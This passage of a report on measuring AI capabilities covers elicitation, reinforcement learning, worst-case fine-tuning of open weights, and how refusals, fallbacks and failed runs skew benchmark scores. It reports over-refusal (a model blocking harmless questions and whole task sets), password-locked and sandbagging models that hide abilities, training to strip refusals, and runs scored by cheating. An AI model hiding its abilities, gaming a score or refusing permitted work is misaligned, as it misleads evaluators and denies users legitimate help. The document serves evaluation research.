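Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment in which teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication in operator notation, reduced the information it needed for a target task by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure detects prior knowledge. But a model with a closely related skill may also need little information to learn a task it has never been able to do. Needing little information therefore shows that the model had something useful to build on, which may be less than the full ability.

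A real ability can also take a lot of data to recover. To check that their locks weren't superficial, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with an ability already hidden. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task first and been locked afterward. The amount of information needed also depends on the training procedure, so a fair comparison has to keep the procedure fixed. Finding a comparison model that lacks the ability but otherwise resembles the original is harder still, and for the most capable models there may be none.

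### Whether the original model ever succeeds

An evaluator can also skip the training and run the original model many times on each task. If the model already succeeds once in a hundred attempts, training that raises its success rate to 90% has made an existing ability more reliable.

Success can be misleading because 16 random guesses at a four-option question will include at least one right answer about 99% of the time. Failure is also ambiguous, since zero successes in 128 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

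A model can also have a hidden ability and never succeed at the task. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models so that they produced random text without the password. These models could write working programs when given the password, but without it they would practically never produce one by chance. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the ability because it works by rewarding correct answers, and the locked models produced none.

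### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

In one kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The model gets no demonstrations, so researchers disagree about whether it can learn to do anything it could not already do.

The case that it can't rests partly on repeated attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* summarizes a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which trained models beat the originals when each had a few attempts but fell behind when each had many. To see how this can happen, suppose the original has a 10% chance on every task, while the trained model has an 80% chance on 60% of the tasks and no chance on the rest:

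| | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 48% | 60% |

The trained model would be far more useful to most people, but the original could solve more tasks in total. We would also expect this pattern in theory, because training has nothing to reward on problems the model never solves, as with the models locked into random text.

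*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes the opposite view. In its experiments, six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained only on single operations from four artificial algebraic systems, such as a simplified code machine with three rotors. They were then tested on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. The original models had failed many of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those previously unsolved problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

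The proposed explanation is that the success rates of individual steps multiply. If a problem has $M$ steps and the model gets each one right with independent probability $p$, it solves the problem with probability $p^M$. Five steps at 30% each give $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% gives $0.7^5$, or 16.8%. Training on single steps can therefore help with long problems that the model would otherwise almost never solve or be rewarded for.

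A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. With enough tries, the original models may have been able to solve some of the problems counted as newly solvable. Whether an increase from 0.24% to 16.8% is a new skill or a more reliable old one therefore depends partly on how a new skill is defined. The paper describes the training as amplifying individual steps, which looks like creating skills at the level of whole problems.

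The disagreement is about results as well as words. Yue and colleagues found that training reduced the number of problems a model could ever solve, whereas in the algebra experiments it increased that number. Both can be true of different models and tasks. The algebra training also made some models worse at single operations they had already mastered, especially in the Llama and Gemma families. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but the models had at most 12 billion parameters and trained for only 100 steps, so the results don't show how often this happens in leading systems.

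### Open weights and worst-case fine-tuning

Some decisions depend on the score after fine-tuning regardless of whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. The clearest case is the decision to release a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards and train the model further, and the developer can't monitor them or take the weights back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends assessing open models by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. For a closed model, it accepts an assessment of the system as the provider runs it.

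Users also don't each have to do the training, because one skilled team can modify the model and publish its copy for everyone else to download. So even if the concern is about novices, the relevant limit on effort is that of the most capable group willing to share its work.

OpenAI tried to estimate this worst case before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary who was expert in reinforcement learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with several open models from other companies.

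The fine-tuned model scored below o3 overall. In biology, it was about level with or slightly ahead of the best open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached its "High" capability level in either field, and the results contributed to the release decision.

The gains in biology came mostly from ending refusals and adding a web browser. In cybersecurity, where the model hadn't refused the test tasks, the improvement was within the margin of error. Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues also reported scores for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers separate the effect of refusals from that of the later training.

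The comparison with other open models is less clean. Let $F(w)$ be the best score that an adversary could reach by fine-tuning weights $w$. The added capability from releasing a new model is then

$$F(w_{\text{new}}) - F(w_{\text{old}})$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the best model already available. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they compared an estimate of $F(w_{\text{new}})$ with the ordinary scores of its rivals. As they acknowledge, this understates what people could already do with the older models, and so tends to exaggerate the new model's contribution. It is a cautious error for a company deciding whether to release.

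The estimate of $F(w_{\text{new}})$ may also be too low, because the team had limited training data and simple scaffolds. Like any other elicited score, the result is a lower bound on what an adversary could extract, although Tse and colleagues describe tests of this kind as giving tighter upper bounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing open models under malicious fine-tuning, and says researchers still lack a clear way to estimate the worst case rigorously.

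The same issue can arise when the developer of a closed model releases a specialized version. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to create GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved security professionals. The new version completed 95% of a set of sensitive security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on. It also beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI evaluated it separately and placed it at the same level as Sol, above the "High" threshold and below "Critical". OpenAI was building a product rather than looking for a worst case, but its results show that a developer can't assume a parent model's score applies to its specialized versions.

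### Performance as a curve over training

The tests for revealing and teaching all look for a boundary, but the underlying quantities change gradually. As with inference budgets, an evaluator can report a curve instead, here with the score as a function of the number of training examples $n$ and the amount of training computation $c$:

$$\theta_{\text{ft}}(n, c) = \theta\big(A_c(w, T_n)\big)$$

Here $T_n$ is a training set of $n$ examples and $A_c$ is a procedure that uses computation $c$. With no training, the function gives the original model's score. Two invented models show what a single fine-tuned score can hide:

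| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 70% | 22% |
| 100 | 72% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 73% |

An evaluator who used 10,000 examples would report 73% for both A and B. A novice with one good demonstration could get almost all of that performance from A but hardly any of it from B. The difference might not matter to a large laboratory. Readers can see this in the table without deciding whether B's improvement between 1 and 100 examples counts as revealing or teaching.

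The horizontal axis can also show how many parameters the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the results across several task types and model sizes.

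Donoway and colleagues divide the excess description length by the number of examples. The way this average changes with more examples gives some information about what training is doing. It falls steadily when training reveals an ability, because later examples add little, but it may rise at first when training teaches a new one, because a model often has to learn several parts of a task before it can combine them. For instance, if a task involves 50 equally common concepts, it takes about 225 random examples on average to include them all. An evaluator who stops at 50 examples may wrongly conclude that fine-tuning doesn't help much.

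Learning the answer format can distort the start of the curve, because a model may learn a phrase such as "The answer is" within a few examples and appear to improve quickly. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They leave open whether the early part of a curve reliably predicts where it will level off.

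## Refusals, safeguards and fallback answers

Before a test, a developer can train its own model to stop refusing. Outside evaluators usually have to test the released system as it is, so it refuses the task in some of their runs. When refusals are common, the score depends heavily on how the evaluator treats those runs.

### How a refusal reaches the evaluator

A model may explicitly refuse a request because it was trained to, or it may do something else instead, such as correcting a false claim it was asked to argue for. A safeguard classifier may also block a request that the model would have answered. According to BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, the classifier on Claude Fable 5 has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious requests, and a separate language model selects which of them to block.

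Some refusals come after the model has started work. LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, recorded 10,552 runs of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Most refusals on its biosecurity tests came almost immediately, which suggests that a classifier had screened the prompt, but most refusals on its other tests came later. In the median run of this kind, the model wrote about 1,900 tokens and ran four commands before the block, and 40% of these runs had already opened a file of biological data.

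The refusal rate also depends on the scaffold. On one of LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi scaffold and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

When Fable 5's new classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, the request goes automatically to a weaker Claude Opus model and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal unless they switch on this fallback. Deployed performance therefore has at least two values, one for the apps and one for the programming interface.

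Refusals are easy to miss in the results. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, explains that a refused run normally goes on to scoring and typically gets a zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect records which model served each request, but when a fallback model answers, Anthropic's interface does not report which policy area triggered the block. The interface can also send later requests in the same run straight to the fallback model, so after a single block the fallback model may do much of a long task.

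### What drug trials do about interrupted treatment

Medical researchers face a similar problem. Some patients in a drug trial stop taking the drug, others need extra medicine, and a few may die before the final measurement. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for testing medicines, calls these "intercurrent events". Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019) defines them as events after treatment starts that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist.

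Before trialists design a trial, ICH asks them to state how the estimand will account for each kind of event. They also specify the treatments, the population, what they will measure in each patient and how they will summarize it. They may handle different events in different ways, but the medical question has to determine the estimand, not the data they happen to have.

E9(R1) describes five strategies. It is about medical studies, mainly randomized trials, so the right-hand column of this table is an extrapolation to AI and not ICH's own advice:

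| Strategy | In a drug trial | For a refused run |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Stopping the drug because of side effects counts as a treatment failure | The refusal counts as a failure |
| Treatment policy | The patient's outcome counts, whatever other medicine they took | Whatever answer arrives counts, including a fallback model's |
| Hypothetical | Researchers estimate the outcome had extra medicine been unavailable | The evaluator estimates the mark had no refusal occurred |
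| While on treatment | Symptoms count up to the time the patient stopped treatment or died | The work counts up to the refusal |
| Principal stratum | Researchers study only patients who would be able to tolerate the drug | The evaluator compares models only on tasks that none of them would refuse |

Let $R = 1$ if the first model or its safeguards decline at any point in a run, and $R = 0$ otherwise. Let $Y$ be the mark when the first model finishes the run itself, $F$ the mark when the fallback model does, and $Y^*$ the mark the first model would have earned on a refused run if nothing had stopped it. The composite, treatment-policy and hypothetical scores are then

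$$\theta_{\text{comp}} = \mathbb{E}[(1-R)Y], \qquad \theta_{\text{pol}} = \mathbb{E}[(1-R)Y + RF], \qquad \theta_{\text{hyp}} = \mathbb{E}[(1-R)Y + RY^*]$$

The composite score suits a customer who has no fallback and gets nothing from a refusal. It measures dangerous capabilities poorly, because a model that refuses everything scores zero regardless of what it can do.

The treatment-policy score suits people who use Anthropic's apps and get the fallback model's answer automatically. ICH points out that trialists generally cannot use this strategy for death, since there is nothing to measure afterward. Similarly, an evaluator has no answer to mark when a model refuses and there is no fallback. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) reports the view that the strategy can account for intercurrent events nobody has identified, whereas the other strategies need researchers to specify them. An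 evaluator can likewise compute a score with fallback without noticing any refusals, but must find the refused runs before using any of the other scoring rules. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that this took some work in Claude Code because the software recorded a switch of model in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

The hypothetical score is the natural one for questions about underlying ability, but "if the model had not refused" is ambiguous. In a medical parallel from ICH, "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none was available or that the patient did not need any. The condition is fairly clear when a classifier causes the refusal, because the classifier can be switched off and the same weights run. It is less clear when the refusal comes from training, because a developer could remove it in several ways, and each would produce a somewhat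 different model.

ICH makes a similar distinction for clinical trials. It thinks regulators may well want to know how patients would have done without rescue medicine. It is more doubtful about asking how patients who quit because of side effects would have done if they had continued, and says a question about all patients continuing is "not well-defined without a thorough discussion of the hypothetical conditions". METR's guidelines treat refusals on ethical grounds as spurious failures, so the intended score is a hypothetical one without those refusals, even when training caused them.

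Scoring the work up to the refusal makes sense mainly for tasks with checkpoints, because a pass-or-fail task usually has nothing to score until the end. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints, and a model passes four before a classifier blocks it. A score of four out of four could overstate the model's ability, since the early checkpoints may have been the easy ones. ICH advises trialists who use this strategy to also report when the events happened, and LatchBio's counts of tokens and commands provide that kind of information.

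### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on June 9, 2026, with the same weights. Fable was for general use and had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, frontier AI development and attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. Anthropic gave Mythos, without the relevant safeguards, only to a small group of approved partners. Outside evaluators had access only to Fable, so they couldn't compare the two models to measure directly how much the safeguards lowered scores.

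Vals AI used Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The 37.6-point difference came from questions Opus answered correctly, so Opus answered at least 37.6% of the questions. It answered at most 44.4%, because Fable answered 55.6% correctly. Fable therefore answered between 55.6% and 62.4% of the questions and was right on 89% to 100% of those, so its low score came almost entirely from the safeguards.

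An average over many subjects can hide an effect of this size. The Vals Index, which combines tests in finance, law, coding and other fields, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, published only the blended score. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, and Opus 4.8 handled at least part of about 8% of the tasks. Anthropic had said that fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions on average in ordinary use. The index probably had a higher share of science questions than ordinary conversations do, so even a score from the system as deployed can differ from what most users experience.

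On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Fable 5 scored 53% with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as a fallback. Opus alone scored a little under 46%. If Opus did about as well on the fallback questions as on the whole test, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points. Fable would then have scored about 49% with refusals counted as failures, still above Opus. At worst, if Opus got every fallback question right, Fable's own share would be 44%, below Opus's score.

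The blended score also makes Fable 5 harder to compare with later models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on a revised version of the index when it came out, while Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. Some of those 60 points came from Opus 4.8's answers, so the one-point gap is weak evidence about the relative ability of Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks with checkable outcomes, reported separate figures for tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and tasks that Opus took over. It said that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks:

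| | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it finished alone | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5, in the same comparison | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.8, in the same comparison | 15.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks that Opus 4.8 took over | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, all tasks | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 24.0% |

This is more informative than a single score, though the figures are not quite consistent. A 65–35 mix of 22.8% and 17.6% would average 21.0%, so the 35% may have been calculated from a different set of runs than the pass rates.

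ARC Prize did not produce a verified score because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to expose its private test questions. In ICH's terms, this is missing data, as when a patient leaves a study, rather than an intercurrent event, so no rule for scoring refusals can supply the result.

A blended score can measure a different model from the one it is listed under. BestHub reports that Fable 5 ranked first on ProgramBench, a programming test, despite refusing all 200 tasks, because Opus 4.8 answered in its place.

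The safeguards also changed. At launch, some of those against frontier AI development intervened without notifying the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's apology for this and its warning that visible safeguards would block more harmless requests until it had improved them. Anthropic revised the system card two days after the launch to describe a visible fallback. Under the original arrangement, outsiders couldn't tell when one of the hidden safeguards had intervened, so they couldn't mark those runs as refused and could only score whatever answer they received.

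Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 and released it again with further safeguards. On APEX-SWE, a software-engineering test by the company Mercor, the new version kept the same name on the leaderboard but scored 54.8%. The June version had scored 65.5%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* attributes the drop to the safeguards, and the model's almost unchanged result on a test of office work supports this.

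### Bounds on the score without refusals

For Fable 5.1, Vals AI used both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% with fallback and 79.03% with refusals as failures, and adds "23 of 267 tasks". The percentages correspond to 227 and 211 passes out of 267 runs. The 23 must be the number of runs that used fallback, because removing 23 passes from 227 would leave 204, or 76.4%. So 16 of the 23 fallback runs passed, and Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the 244 it completed alone. Four treatments of the same runs give:

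| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as failures | 211 / 267 | 79.0% |
| Fallback answers counted | 227 / 267 | 85.0% |
| Fallback runs dropped | 211 / 244 | 86.5% |
| Score had nothing been refused | between 211 / 267 and 234 / 267 | 79.0% to 87.6% |

The range in the last row requires no assumption about how Fable 5.1 would have done on the 23 runs. It might have failed them all, which leaves 211 passes, or passed them all, which makes 234. More generally, $Y^*$ has to lie between 0 and 1, so

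$$\theta_{\text{comp}} \;\le\; \theta_{\text{hyp}} \;\le\; \theta_{\text{comp}} + P(R = 1)$$

The range is as wide as the refusal rate, here 8.6 points. Repeating the test reduces sampling error, which comes on top of this range, but it narrows the range itself only if the refusal rate falls.

The range narrows to between 85.0% and 87.6% if we assume that Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well as the fallback models on the refused runs. That assumption is plausible for a stronger model, but Opus 5 is close enough to the Fable models on some tests to leave some doubt.

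Dropping the fallback runs also involves an assumption. The resulting 86.5% is the score without refusals only if Fable 5.1 would have passed the refused runs as often as the others, or about 20 out of 23. The fallback models passed 16. The refused tasks may have been harder than the rest, or the Opus models may have been worse at them, and these figures don't show which.

On SRE Bench, named after the job of keeping online services running, fallback affected 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 runs. Vals AI gave the model 22.90% (60 passes) with fallback and 10.69% (28 passes) with refusals counted as failures. It passed 28 of the 67 runs it completed alone, or 41.8%. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%, depending on how many of the other 195 runs it passed. An evaluator could truthfully report 11%, 23% or 42%, but could infer almost nothing from these runs about how the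 model would do on the full test with its safeguards off.

By November 16, 2026, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the Vals Index with 71.31%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 70.85%. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) gives these scores without a breakdown of refusals. In September, counting fallback runs as failures lowered Fable 5.1's index score by 1.02 points. The same loss would put Fable 5.2 behind Sonnet 5.5, unless Sonnet's score also included fallback answers.

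### Why dropping refused tasks biases comparisons

Suppose two models have the same ability. Each can solve 90% of 60 general programming tasks and 40% of 40 security tasks, so each would score 70% on the full set. Model A refuses 30 of the security tasks and model B refuses none. If the evaluator drops A's refusals, A's expected score is 58 out of 70, or 82.9%, while B's is still 70%. A appears to lead by 13 points because its score leaves out most of the harder tasks.

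Dropping the same 30 tasks for both models makes their scores comparable again, but it can hide real differences. If B could solve 80% of the dropped security tasks, it would score 86% on the full set, 16 points more than A. On the 70 shared tasks, its lead would be only 5.7 points.

Tessl, which sells tools for programming agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the 917 scenarios that both models completed. Fable scored 92.9 and Opus 92.0. Tessl left out 26 scenarios that Fable refused and Opus finished, and it acknowledged that the near-tie applies only to tasks Fable agreed to do. If those refusals counted as zeros, Fable's average over all 943 scenarios would be 90.3. Opus would then lead if it averaged more than about 32 points on the 26 scenarios, which seems likely because it completed them.

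Refusals are rarely spread randomly across tasks. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on pathogens and seldom refused routine data processing. It answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one therapeutics benchmark. LatchBio concluded that it could not easily compare the model's ability with that of Opus 5 because the sample was small and the remaining tasks differed in difficulty.

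Comparing models on tasks that none of them *happened* to refuse also differs from the principal-stratum strategy, which needs tasks that none of them *would* refuse. ICH insists on this distinction for patients. A task with a 20% chance of refusal on each run has a 33% chance of no refusals in five runs ($0.8^5$), so it can easily be included in the shared set by chance. Refusals also depend on the scaffold, so a task may belong in the stratum in Claude Code but not in Pi. An evaluator can get close to the right set by running each task many times in one fixed scaffold. The result then applies only to harmless tasks, so it is of little use to a safety team, although it is enough for a buyer who needs only those tasks.

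### A persuasion study under two refusal rules

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, tested how refusals affect a set of rankings. They adapted nine published tests of persuasion and ran them all on the same fifteen models. Some tests involved honest argument, such as convincing a simulated person to eat less meat, and others involved manipulation, such as playing a con artist who asks for donations. Five of the seven academic studies behind these tests did not mention refusals.

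The researchers scored refused and empty attempts as zero in their main analysis and excluded them in a second. They measured agreement between tests with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across the eight tests with reliable results, the average correlation was 0.252 with these attempts scored as zero and 0.342 with them excluded, a difference of 0.090 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.14).

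A few extreme cases caused most of the change. Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a codeword, and this accounted for 0.054 of the 0.090 change. Nearly all the rest came from the con-artist test, where Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused almost every attempt. Even without refusals, the tests agreed only weakly, so the scoring rule explains some of the disagreement but not most of it.

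These figures include only direct refusals, and indirect ones mattered more. One test asked models to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Models declined, directly or indirectly, between 12% and 84% of the paragraphs, and those that declined most scored lowest. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the claim, the ranking changed greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of its supporting paragraphs, compared with a median of 63% across models, and the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

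Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that persuasion scores mix ability with willingness, so a low score on a manipulation test may reflect strong safeguards. Their evidence that the scores mix ability with willingness is convincing, and they recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% success rate covers only about 36% of the paragraphs, and the model may have supported the more believable claims, so the figure should not be read as its ability on the whole test. If the model had always argued as asked, its success rate would be between about 33% and 97%, using the same bounds as for Terminal-Bench.

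### What helpful-only variants can stand in for

Academic researchers usually test released models, which makes it hard to separate ability from willingness. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers can test a model before its final safety training. Developers can also make a helpful-only variant, which refuses little or nothing.

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign without human help. The released model refused, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version attempted the tasks but performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously. This is much better evidence of limited ability than refusals are, although its strength depends on how much elicitation Anthropic did.

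How well a variant represents the released model depends on how the developer made it. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so its score on a blocked task is close to what Fable would score with its classifiers off. But a model like Mythos may still decline some tasks because of its training. A variant trained to refuse less has different weights, and some of the difference in its scores may come from that training. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models only to stop refusing, most scores fell and no hidden performance returned. A helpful-only score can therefore understate what the released weights could do, and a variant that never refuses may still be sandbagging.

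A helpful-only score is also the wrong figure for customers to use when choosing a model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. A security professional who chose Fable 5 because of Mythos 5's results would mostly get performance close to that of Opus 4.8.

Developers can check a variant by comparing it with the released model on tasks that neither refuses. If the variant does much worse, its extra training has probably damaged it, and its scores on the refused tasks are probably too low as well. Similar scores are reassuring but are weaker evidence, because the two versions differ most on the kinds of requests that the released model declines.

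## Crashed, timed-out and rule-breaking runs

Even a helpful-only variant that refuses nothing will have runs that go wrong. The server may crash, the answer may come back blank, or the model may run out of tokens halfway through a task. The task itself may also be faulty, or the model may get full marks by cheating. The results file may show only a 0 or a 1 for any of these runs, so the evaluator has to find the cause before deciding how to count the run.

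| Cause | Usual treatment | What the score then estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the testing software or hosting service | Run it again | Success when the equipment works |
| Blank answer | Retry, and count it as a failure if it stays blank | Success, with the model's own failures to answer included |
| Budget used up | Count it as a failure, or let the run continue | Success within that budget, or within a larger one |
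| Broken task | Repair or remove it for every model | Success on the sound tasks |
| Cheating | Count it as a failure, or close the loophole and rerun | Success by the rules given the model's usual behavior, or success if it couldn't cheat |

How to count crashed runs depends on what the score is for. A company buying an online service would want the provider's crashes to count as failures, just as a commuter may want breakdowns included in the average bus journey time.

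### Crashes and retries

If 10% of runs crash at random and the model succeeds in 70% of the runs that finish, counting crashes as failures gives a score of 63%. Rerunning the crashed runs gives 70% on average. Dropping them does too, but only because the crashes are random. Long runs have more time to crash. If the software has a 5% chance of failing in each hour, 95% of one-hour runs will finish but only 60% of ten-hour runs ($0.95^{10}$). Dropping the crashed runs would then remove mostly long ones, which tend to come from hard tasks. Rerunning them keeps every task in the score but still favors attempts that happen to finish quickly. Resuming them from a saved state avoids both problems.

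The decision to rerun shouldn't depend on whether the run passed. Say a model passes 50 of 100 runs, and the evaluator suspects that a glitch affected 20 of the 100, 10 passes and 10 failures. If the model's true success rate is 50%, rerunning all 20 leaves the expected score at 50%. Rerunning only the failures raises it to 55%, and rerunning only the passes lowers it to 45%.

METR's 2024 rule forbids using discretion over reruns to lower a score, so it rules out the 45% but allows the 55%. The rule suits a safety evaluation but would be bad for comparing two products, because the seller whose product got more reruns would have an advantage. Buyers need the evaluator to set a rerun rule in advance and apply it to every model.

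### Blank answers

In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe such a rule for a test of Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi civic knowledge. Each model gets 2,048 tokens per question. If the answer is blank or a temporary error occurs, the software retries up to twice with 8,192 tokens and logs any recovery. A refusal that recurs on every attempt counts as a failure and is also reported separately.

Claude Fable 5 returned blanks on the same seven questions in three runs, even with the larger budget. Anthropic's interface labeled the blanks as refusals on cybersecurity grounds, although the questions asked about everyday Iraqi words such as those for "now" and "good". None of the other 26 systems refused any questions. Fable came 16th with an overall score of 86.4. Answering all seven correctly would have raised its score by at most 2.8 points, enough to tie with the model in eighth place.

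The retries helped separate persistent refusals from passing faults, but they also gave some models more tokens than others. A model that ran out of tokens before writing anything got a second try with four times as many, while a model that wrote a hasty wrong answer within the first 2,048 tokens did not.

An implausible score can also reveal a fault. Two models in the study scored near zero on one half of the test, and one of them scored below random guessing on that half but normally on the other. Alseelawi and Aljumaily publicly retracted both results and tested the models again.

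Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, gave blanks a zero on a set of expert-written questions about language and literature. In one part of the study, 17 models answered reworded versions of 222 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the answers. One model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, produced no readable answer to 757 of its 2,131 prompts. The effect on its comparison with a sibling model was large:

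| Treatment of blanks | Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | Ministral 3 14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as zero (222 questions) | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Excluded (199 questions) | 29.8% | 28.3% |

Excluding the blanks reversed the order of the two models. It also removed 23 questions on which the Reasoning model had failed every version. Losing these questions doesn't seem to explain the reversal, since the Instruct model's score hardly changed without them. But the Reasoning model may have answered the easier wordings of the remaining questions. In another part of the study, it returned no blanks, and human markers gave it 29.7%, compared with 34.9% for Instruct. These results aren't directly comparable, because the answers and markers were different, but they are a good reason to doubt that Reasoning is the better model.

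The failed records contained token codes but no readable text, which suggests a technical fault. If users would get the same blanks, the 19.3% is a fair estimate of deployed performance on this test, but if the fault lay in the testing setup, we can learn little about the model from the zeros.

### Runs that reach a limit

Let $\theta(b)$ be the probability that a model solves a task within a budget $b$. If the evaluator wants to know $\theta(b)$, a run that reaches the limit without a solution is a failure. A customer who will pay for at most two million tokens per task needs to know $\theta(b)$ for that budget.

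If the evaluator wants to know what the model could do with a larger budget $b'$, the outcome of a run that reached the original limit is unknown. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Similarly, when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, it shows only that they survived at least that long. Suppose 60 of 100 runs pass, 25 fail before the limit and 15 reach it. The score within the original budget is 60%. With more tokens, it could be from 60% to 75%, by the same reasoning as for refused runs.

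Dropping the 15 runs would give 60 out of 85, or 70.6%. This assumes those runs would eventually have passed as often as the others. They might have done worse if the model was repeating the same steps, or better if it was making steady progress on a long task.

The most direct way to find out what a larger budget would change is to let the stopped runs continue. But a model that has been told its budget may adjust to it, for example by skipping checks to save tokens, so extending its run doesn't show what it would have done with the larger budget from the start. If the limit is in hours, a slow hosting service can also use up the time. If the goal is to measure success within a set number of tokens, runs stopped by such delays should be classified as crashes.

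### Broken tasks

A task may be impossible as written, or its scoring program may reject correct answers. Repairing or removing the task changes $D$, the collection of tasks, so evaluators have to apply the change to every model in the comparison. Inspecting only the tasks a new model fails can also introduce bias, because evaluators will find faults that lowered its score and miss those that raised it, such as a test that accepts incomplete work.

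METR released a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR removed flawed tasks and added longer ones. METR (2026) produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the old suite, and most fell within the old confidence intervals. Some of the other models were no longer publicly available, so their scores still come from the old suite.

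### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon to express AI performance in human terms. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, not that it can work for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results. If $T$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the horizon, the curve has the form

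$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta \ln(h/T)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}}$$

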